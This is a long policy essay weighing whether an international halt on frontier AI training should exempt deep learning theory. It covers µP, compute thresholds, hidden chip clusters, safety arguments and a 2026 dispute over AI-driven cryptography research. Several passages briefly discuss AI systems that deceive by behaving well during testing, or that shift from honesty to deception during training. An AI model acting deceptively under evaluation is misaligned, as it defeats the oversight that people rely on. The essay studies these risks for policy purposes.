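Reviewing runs above 10^22 FLOP would miss most of the experiments behind a rule like µP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, puts the training of the 6.7-billion-weight version at 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth above the monitoring threshold. The next smaller version, with 2.7 billion weights, took 4.8 × 10^21 and would have needed no approval. The search for the larger model's settings took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP over 467 trials, so even if inspectors counted them as a single run, it would reach only about a twelfth of the threshold. Each of the shorter trials took about 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 chip can do in roughly half an hour at half its rated speed. At that speed, eight H100s could finish the whole search in less than two and a half days.

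A developer could prepare for a much larger run in the same way, because the small network can stay the same size however large the final one is. Before a run at the 10^24 cap, a developer could do about twelve searches of this size and stay below the threshold.

Many other innovations needed as little computation. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the computation used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would limiting total computation to the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. All the experiments in the original transformer paper together used just 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

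Of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list, 24 took less than 10^22 FLOP in total and none reached 10^24, the two compute thresholds in the MIRI draft. Hardware figures were available for 23 of the 36, and 15 of those used no more capacity than sixteen H100s, the most that the draft would leave unmonitored. Individual runs were smaller than these totals suggest. The experiments behind Chinchilla's scaling laws took about 10^23 FLOP in total, but they covered more than 400 models, an average of less than 3 × 10^20 FLOP each.

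µP is not on the list. By Barnett's method it would count as one of the more expensive innovations, because *Tensor Programs V* reports two full-size GPT-3 runs of about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP each, one with the new settings and one with the old. Finding the settings was cheap, but showing that they worked at scale would have required the inspectors' approval twice.

The estimates may be too low because Barnett could not count failed experiments, or later work by other groups to confirm that an idea held up in larger models. They may also be too high, because the researchers had plenty of computation and little reason to use less. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and inspectors would see much more of the research than the older figures suggest. But Barnett expects that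 researchers under a strict cap would run smaller experiments, abandon poor ideas sooner and turn to innovations that take less computation to develop. Theory would be an obvious place to look for such innovations.

Inspectors would not see a project run on hidden chips. Scher and colleagues think that governments could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. At half their rated speed with 16-bit numbers, 100 hidden H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in just under eight months. Nobody would check the project's code against a whitelist, so the chips' owners could use any published theory. A ban on theory would at least reduce the supply of new theory. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Theorists' effort would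 not fall in this way if theory stayed legal.

### Theory as a substitute for large experiments

Scher argues that researchers who want to push the frontier must test their ideas at scale, which makes them easier to detect. A theory that correctly predicted the results of large runs from small ones would reduce that need, and µP already does this to some extent. *Tensor Programs V* points out that researchers often develop an idea on a small model and then find that their settings work badly on a large one. The idea may still be sound, but finding out requires expensive full-size runs. Settings that transfer reliably from small models to large ones remove this cause of failure.

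µP also makes the effect of width more predictable. The researchers widened a four-layer version of GPT-3 from 256 to 32,768 units without changing the tuned settings. Apart from one brief stretch early in training, the wider networks did at least as well as the narrower ones at every stage. In the conventional setup, a wider network can do worse. Someone working in secret who could rely on this pattern would need fewer large runs to judge whether an idea was worth pursuing.

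A developer could also use an approved run as the large experiment that tests a theory. Code review is supposed to catch anyone who brings a new method to a monitored cluster, but if the method consists of a few numbers, the developer can declare them as ordinary settings and train the model with the inspectors' permission.

However, many promising ideas still fail at scale, as the practitioners Scher cites have found. Theory can also miss problems that appear only in the full-size run. The theory of wide networks assumes exact arithmetic, so it could not have predicted the rounding errors that made the researchers switch to 32-bit numbers in the GPT-3 experiment.

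A cap on computation might also prevent developers from benefiting much from secret discoveries. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme model in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training computation to use them. In that model, new discoveries made under a fixed cap would eventually stop producing more capable systems until someone raised or evaded the cap. The real world is less extreme, but the largest known gains did depend on scale.

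Gundlach and colleagues found the evidence for that dependence in small experiments. They also compared a modern transformer with one that lacked four later improvements, and the benefit of those improvements was about the same at every size they tested. A researcher could measure that kind of benefit in runs that no inspector would review. Small experiments are much less reliable for predicting the eventual size of an advantage that grows with scale, and the same study's estimate of total progress shows this in its very wide range. A company with one approved run at the cap would probably want better evidence before risking that run on a new idea, but a secret project with no large cluster might have to take the risk.

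## The arguments for and against exempting theory

Officials cannot reliably tell in advance which theory will help developers, and inspectors cannot reliably stop developers from using it in training runs. Drafters therefore have to choose between the risk of banning research that would help make AI safe and the risk of exempting research that would make dangerous AI cheaper to build.

### Time to understand AI

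The main argument for an exemption starts from the purpose of a halt:

1. A halt should give people time to learn how to build advanced AI safely.
2. To learn this, they need to know why training produces the behaviour it does.
3. Deep learning theory is a good way to find out.
4. A halt that banned theory would therefore waste much of the time it bought.

Some supporters of a halt doubt that anyone can make superintelligence safe soon enough, and would rather use the time to pursue other routes to a better future, such as copying human minds into computers. They would lose little from a ban on theory. But governments would still need a basis for deciding when to end the halt. If several developers presented safety plans, officials without an established science to consult would struggle to tell a sound plan from one that was merely presented with confidence. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory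 of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a technology is hard to regulate when no one can clearly describe it.

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why safety might require understanding training. Infinitely many functions can match the same training data and still differ on other inputs. If training uses only questions whose answers people can check, a network that gives true answers and one that gives answers people will believe could score equally well, then give different answers to questions that nobody can check. The optimizer, the design of the network and the order of the data all influence which kind of network results. AISI wants theorists to work out how these factors affect the result, so that developers can steer training instead of only testing the finished model.

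Average-case guarantees are not enough for this purpose. AISI discusses oversight methods that would make a system honest in all but a fraction ε of cases. If ε is one in a thousand, a system that makes 1,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of failing at least once (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63). One failure could be disastrous if the decisions concern, say, drug doses or laboratory security.

A sceptic could reply that engineers built capable networks without knowing why they work, and might make them safe in the same way. That is possible, but trial and error requires people to notice the errors. Deception is harder to notice than a bad translation because a deceptive system behaves well during testing.

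The most doubtful part of the argument is the claim that theory can supply the missing understanding. Simon and his thirteen co-authors think it can. They describe an emerging "learning mechanics", a physics of the training process that would predict overall quantities, such as the loss, without tracking every weight. They also expect it to support mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers look for the mechanisms behind a trained network's behaviour. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal values, and that only a few features are active at once. If theorists could establish when these assumptions hold, an auditor would know when a search for harmful features was likely to miss some.

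Singular learning theory offers a more specific proposal. It describes each solution that a network might learn by two numbers: its average loss per example, L, and its learning coefficient, λ. The coefficient measures how quickly the surrounding region of good weights shrinks as one demands a lower loss. For a single weight w, it is ½ if the loss is w² and ¼ if the loss is w⁴. Given n training examples, Bayesian statistics favours the solution with the lowest value of

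n × L + λ × ln n

leaving out smaller terms. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complicated one, but a coefficient 10 lower. With 1,000 examples, the higher loss adds 10 to its total and the lower coefficient subtracts 69, so the simple solution wins. Above about 9,100 examples, the complicated one does. Proponents hope that similar measurements could warn of a sudden change during training, perhaps from honesty to deception. Developers do not train networks by Bayesian methods, however, so the formula is at best an approximation to what happens in practice. The proponents also concede that progress on their theory would not guarantee safety on its own.

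Other safety researchers are more pessimistic. In an online debate about a proposed "science of deep learning" for alignment, one critic ranked it among the least useful things a safety researcher could do, since many academics had spent years on the same questions without settling them. Simon and colleagues reply that the largest networks are recent, that experiments on them are easy to measure, and that major sciences usually take several decades to develop. They expect theorists to answer their ten main open questions within a decade. If a halt lasted only three or four years, an exemption would probably produce an incomplete theory.

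### Free inquiry and work done on paper

A second case for exemption does not depend on theory making AI safer:

1. Governments should restrict research only to prevent serious harm.
2. Most deep learning theory does little for developers.
3. Governments could not stop the useful part, because theorists can do it on paper.
4. A ban would therefore cost a lot and prevent little harm.

The loss would be unusually large under the MIRI draft, because no party could fund, teach or publish research on a banned topic. It would also extend beyond computer science. Simon and colleagues compare neural networks to steam engines, which engineers built before anyone understood thermodynamics. The theory that followed explained much more than engines, and they think a theory of learning could likewise help explain the brain. People who expect superintelligence to end in catastrophe can value these benefits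 and still support a ban. They disagree with the ban's opponents mainly about how far theory increases the danger.

Most past theory added little to capabilities, but future theory may add more. Simon and colleagues want a mature theory to greatly reduce the need for hyperparameter tuning. If the field achieves goals like this, more of its results will be useful to developers, and an exemption that seems harmless at the start of a long halt could become less so.

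Theorists also do less of their work on paper than the argument suggests. Simon and colleagues advise newcomers to run experiments frequently and to try to include some in every paper. These experiments are usually too small for inspectors to notice, but a ban could instead work through salaries, university posts and journals. Most theorists who could no longer earn a living from a subject, or get credit for their results, would presumably move to another. A few would carry on in private, and if one of them posted a useful result, governments could not recall it. A ban would therefore not stop all theoretical work, but it could still reduce it.

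### Help for developers

The main argument against an exemption is that safety researchers and developers need much of the same knowledge:

1. Someone who understands how a network works can usually see how to make it work better.
2. Developers can profit from partial understanding, while safety requires something much more complete.
3. Theory will therefore make AI more capable before it makes AI safe.

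Those who argue this way expect a trained network to be full of accidents and workarounds. They think a researcher who studied its insides to control what the network aims at would also find waste and errors to remove. A participant in the online debate gave the example of someone who studies training, discovers that only certain parts of a component matter, removes the rest, and uses the saved computation to make the network larger. Another participant disagreed, arguing that training already works so well for developers that they have neglected the question of what networks learn, which leaves easy discoveries for safety researchers.

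The research agendas suggest that both sides have a point. The table shows five questions drawn from the lists by AISI and by Simon and colleagues, with a plausible use for each answer.

| Question | Use for safety | Use for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Why do some learning rates and batch sizes work better than others? | Steering training away from harmful behaviour | Cheaper and more stable runs |
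| What determines the exponents in scaling laws? | Forecasting abilities before a run | Finding designs that improve faster |
| Why do Adam and Muon outperform plain gradient descent? | Learning which solutions each optimizer favours | Inventing a better optimizer |
| What exactly is a feature? | Checking the tools that auditors use | Removing parts that do little |
| How quickly does further training erase safety training? | Deciding when to test a model again | Preserving other skills in the same way |

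The first three questions are close to the research that produced µP and Muon. The last two matter more for safety, although developers could find some use for the answers too. Singular learning theory could also help both safety researchers and developers. AISI asks whether the theory's learning coefficients can predict sudden changes in "capability or honesty", and someone who could predict when a network would acquire a skill would also know roughly how much data the network needed to learn it.

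The order in which theory's benefits have arrived so far favours the opponents of an exemption. Simon and colleagues name four areas where theory is already useful: scaling laws, rules for hyperparameters, new optimizers and data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. The first three mostly save computation. Data attribution could help safety researchers trace bad behaviour to its source. One version uses the neural tangent kernel, so even a theory of networks that learn no features has a possible use in safety.

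Theorists also work closely with developers. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that supports his research, Simon said that large AI companies have teams that measure how each hyperparameter should change with the others. When such a team finds a clean pattern, it can hand the problem to a theorist, who can often explain it. He also said that developers used µP widely around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Kunin told the same interviewer that predicting scaling exponents in advance would be "a huge win for developing more powerful systems". Imbue hopes that theory will make deep learning systems "easier to build openly, and harder to monopolize". Many people would welcome this in ordinary times, but during a halt it would let more groups build a forbidden system.

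An effective halt would weaken the argument considerably. Gaining capabilities before safety is most dangerous when developers can use each new insight in a larger model within months. If a cap on computation stopped them, safety researchers would have time to catch up. Even critics who expect capabilities to come first accept that the world could try to turn AI into a proper science if something kept that work from leading to catastrophe along the way. So an exemption looks much safer to someone who trusts the cap than to someone who expects hidden clusters of chips.

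### A stock of unused results

Opponents of an exemption also worry about what happens after a halt:

1. Theory published during a halt remains available afterwards.
2. A halt could collapse suddenly, or a country could break it in secret.
3. Whoever resumed training could then use several years of improvements at once.

The estimates of past progress give a rough idea of how much theory could add during a halt. Suppose methods would otherwise improve threefold a year, and theory accounts for 12% of that on a logarithmic scale, the upper limit if measured scaling laws don't count as theory. Theory alone would then multiply training efficiency by 3^0.12 ≈ 1.14 each year, or by about 3.7 over a ten-year halt. If measured scaling laws do count, theory's share could be as high as 28%, which would multiply efficiency by about 22 over the ten years.

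Sixteen H100 chips need two years to perform 10^24 operations. A 3.7-fold gain would let them reach the same result in about six and a half months, and a 22-fold gain in about five weeks. If a ban cut theorists' effort to a tenth, the upper end of Scher's guess for criminalised research, and progress fell in proportion, methods would still improve by about 14% over the decade under the narrower definition.

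These figures could be much too high, because some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large runs, and nobody could try them at full size during the halt. They could also be too low if AI systems greatly increased the amount of theory produced.

Governments could prepare for a planned end to a halt by raising the cap slowly, but they could not do this if the agreement collapsed. Published theory does have an advantage, since officials could read it to learn roughly how far methods had improved and lower the cap to match, to about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP after a 3.7-fold gain. If theory continued only in secret, they would have to guess how much a forbidden project could do with its chips.

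Safety research would accumulate too. A developer who resumed training after ten years of open theory might know far better how to avoid a disaster than one who resumed after ten years without it. That knowledge would help only if the developer applied the safety results as well as the cheaper training methods, and a country that had just broken an agreement in order to get ahead of its rivals might not take the time to do both.

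### When AI systems do the theory

All these arguments change if AI can produce theory faster than people can. Simon and colleagues think AI is unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory on its own, and expect human experts to stay involved. They also argue that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can understand, unless they trust the systems to oversee themselves.

AI systems are already speeding up some expert mathematical work. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 2026) reports that at least three AI companies told American officials they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computation.

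Learning theory suits AI systems less well than pure mathematics does. A mathematical conjecture is a precise statement, and a program called a proof checker can verify a formal proof of it. In the history of µP, by contrast, the hard part was asking which scaling rules let a network learn features. Practice would not have changed if an AI system had produced Hayou's proof in 2022. A proof checker also cannot establish whether real networks satisfy a theorem's assumptions, so someone still has to test them. Once a theorist has posed the question well, though, an AI system could search for the rule and run the small experiments too.

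Automated theory research would make an exemption riskier. A clause written for a few thousand academics would also cover a data centre that searched continuously for better training rules. The system doing the search would be automating AI research, which the sponsors of the American bill want to prevent. The argument that work on paper can't be policed would matter less, since this work would run on chips.

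Monitoring the chips would still be hard, because searching for theorems takes few of them. A language model with 100 billion active weights uses about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce each token, or two per active weight. Sixteen H100s, the most the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, could therefore produce up to about 3.4 billion tokens a day at half their rated speed, though moving data to and from memory usually makes real systems slower. If each attempt at a proof took a million tokens, the chips could make thousands of attempts a day. The search would require a capable model, but copies of such models already exist.

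AI could help safety research in the same way. If theorists working without AI would need a decade to answer the questions that Simon and colleagues list, a halt might end before they finish. But if AI wrote a long theory of deception, people would have to judge whether it was true, relevant and complete. A proof checker could settle only part of that, so human understanding could become the slowest step in safety research. Developers, by contrast, would only need to see that a new training rule worked.

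### The dispute over cryptography

American officials and AI companies are now arguing over a real restriction on mathematical research. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

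The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to pause such research, and all three did so, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei reported that it was unclear whether every company had complied, and the joint statement does not mention a pause. The sources said the NSA is also considering security clearances for industry staff who do sensitive cryptographic work, and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules. Governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

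The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser called for careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), but opposed slowing the research, since no one can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies. Cryptographers traditionally trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make these decisions.

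The case resembles a ban on learning theory. Anyone can copy the restricted knowledge once it is public, and researchers elsewhere could find it independently. The restriction also affects people, not just results. One of the Reuters sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. The harm from the pause also depends on what rivals do. One source said the pause had taken nearly two months at Anthropic and noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. The MIRI draft would bind both China and the United States, which would remove much of this objection if both complied.

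The episode also suggests that secrecy can work for a while. VandeHei reports that the government and the companies had discussed the problem privately since the summer and kept it secret for months. But only a few companies with very capable models were involved, whereas thousands of people can study learning theory, and they need much less equipment.

Cryptography is in one respect easier to restrict than deep learning theory, because its dangerous results are easier to recognise. An attack threatens a particular system, and cryptographers can estimate how many operations it takes. The danger of a training rule depends on the rule it is compared with and on whether it works at scale, which may not be known for years.

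Delay also has a clearer purpose in cryptography. Replacement standards are ready, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. Once most users have switched, an attack on the old methods will be much less useful, although it could still expose old recorded messages. A cheaper way to train AI would not lose its usefulness in this way, so drafters who restricted learning theory would have to keep the restriction for as long as they wanted to limit capabilities.

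The NSA's aims also differ from those of the MIRI drafters. The agency would keep dangerous knowledge for the American government by asking to see findings first, while the drafters want no government to use such knowledge to advance AI. A similar rule for learning theory would therefore give officials the methods the agreement was meant to withhold.

### Positions between a ban and an exemption

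Drafters could treat all theory as controlled research. Governments would monitor it and forbid a topic only if it began to yield training methods. This would preserve most of the scientific and safety benefits of theory. However, theorists would give up some privacy, and a ban on a topic would often come too late, as it would have for µP.

Officials could instead require theorists to wait, say, two years before publishing. This would keep public methods two years behind private ones but would not slow their growth after the first two years. If theory improves training efficiency by 14% a year, public methods would stay about 23% less efficient than they would otherwise be. With such a delay, the 2020 definition of µP would have appeared in about 2022, and *Tensor Programs V* in 2024. The benefit shrinks if someone else finds the result sooner, which AI systems make more likely. Safety researchers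 would also have to wait, and errors would go uncorrected for longer because fewer people could check the work.

Letting approved safety researchers read unpublished results would reduce that drawback. The government would then have to decide who qualified, and many theorists move between universities and AI companies. Each additional reader would also make a leak more likely. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials already fear that China could steal the American companies' cryptographic work. A shared archive of promising training methods would be just as attractive a target.

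A ban limited to certain topics would let most theorists work normally. Drafters could exempt research on generalisation, interpretability and toy networks, but control research on optimizers, scaling laws and how training settings change with model size. Some people who want a science of deep learning for safety might accept this, since one of them wrote that the difference between Adam and plain gradient descent is only vaguely related to alignment. AISI would lose more, because it wants to know how optimizers and learning rates affect harmful behaviour. Researchers could also try to present a scaling study as work on a permitted topic.

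A ban could also exempt theory by people but restrict theory by AI systems. This would slow the growth of unused results and preserve most academic freedom, but it would deprive safety researchers of their fastest tools, perhaps when they most needed them. Officials would also have to decide how much AI help a person could accept. A theorist might ask a model to check one line of algebra or to find the whole theorem, and the published paper could look the same in both cases.

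Finally, governments could leave theory free and keep lowering the cap on computation, as the older draft treaty would. This wouldn't restrict theorists directly, but the burden would fall on everyone who trained large models for permitted purposes. Each time the cap fell, any use that benefited less than average from the new methods would end up with a worse model. After a 22-fold gain in training efficiency, the cap would have to drop from 10^24 FLOP to about 4.6 × 10^22, less than five times the level at which monitoring begins. Anyone who ignored the cap and trained on a hidden cluster would keep the whole gain.
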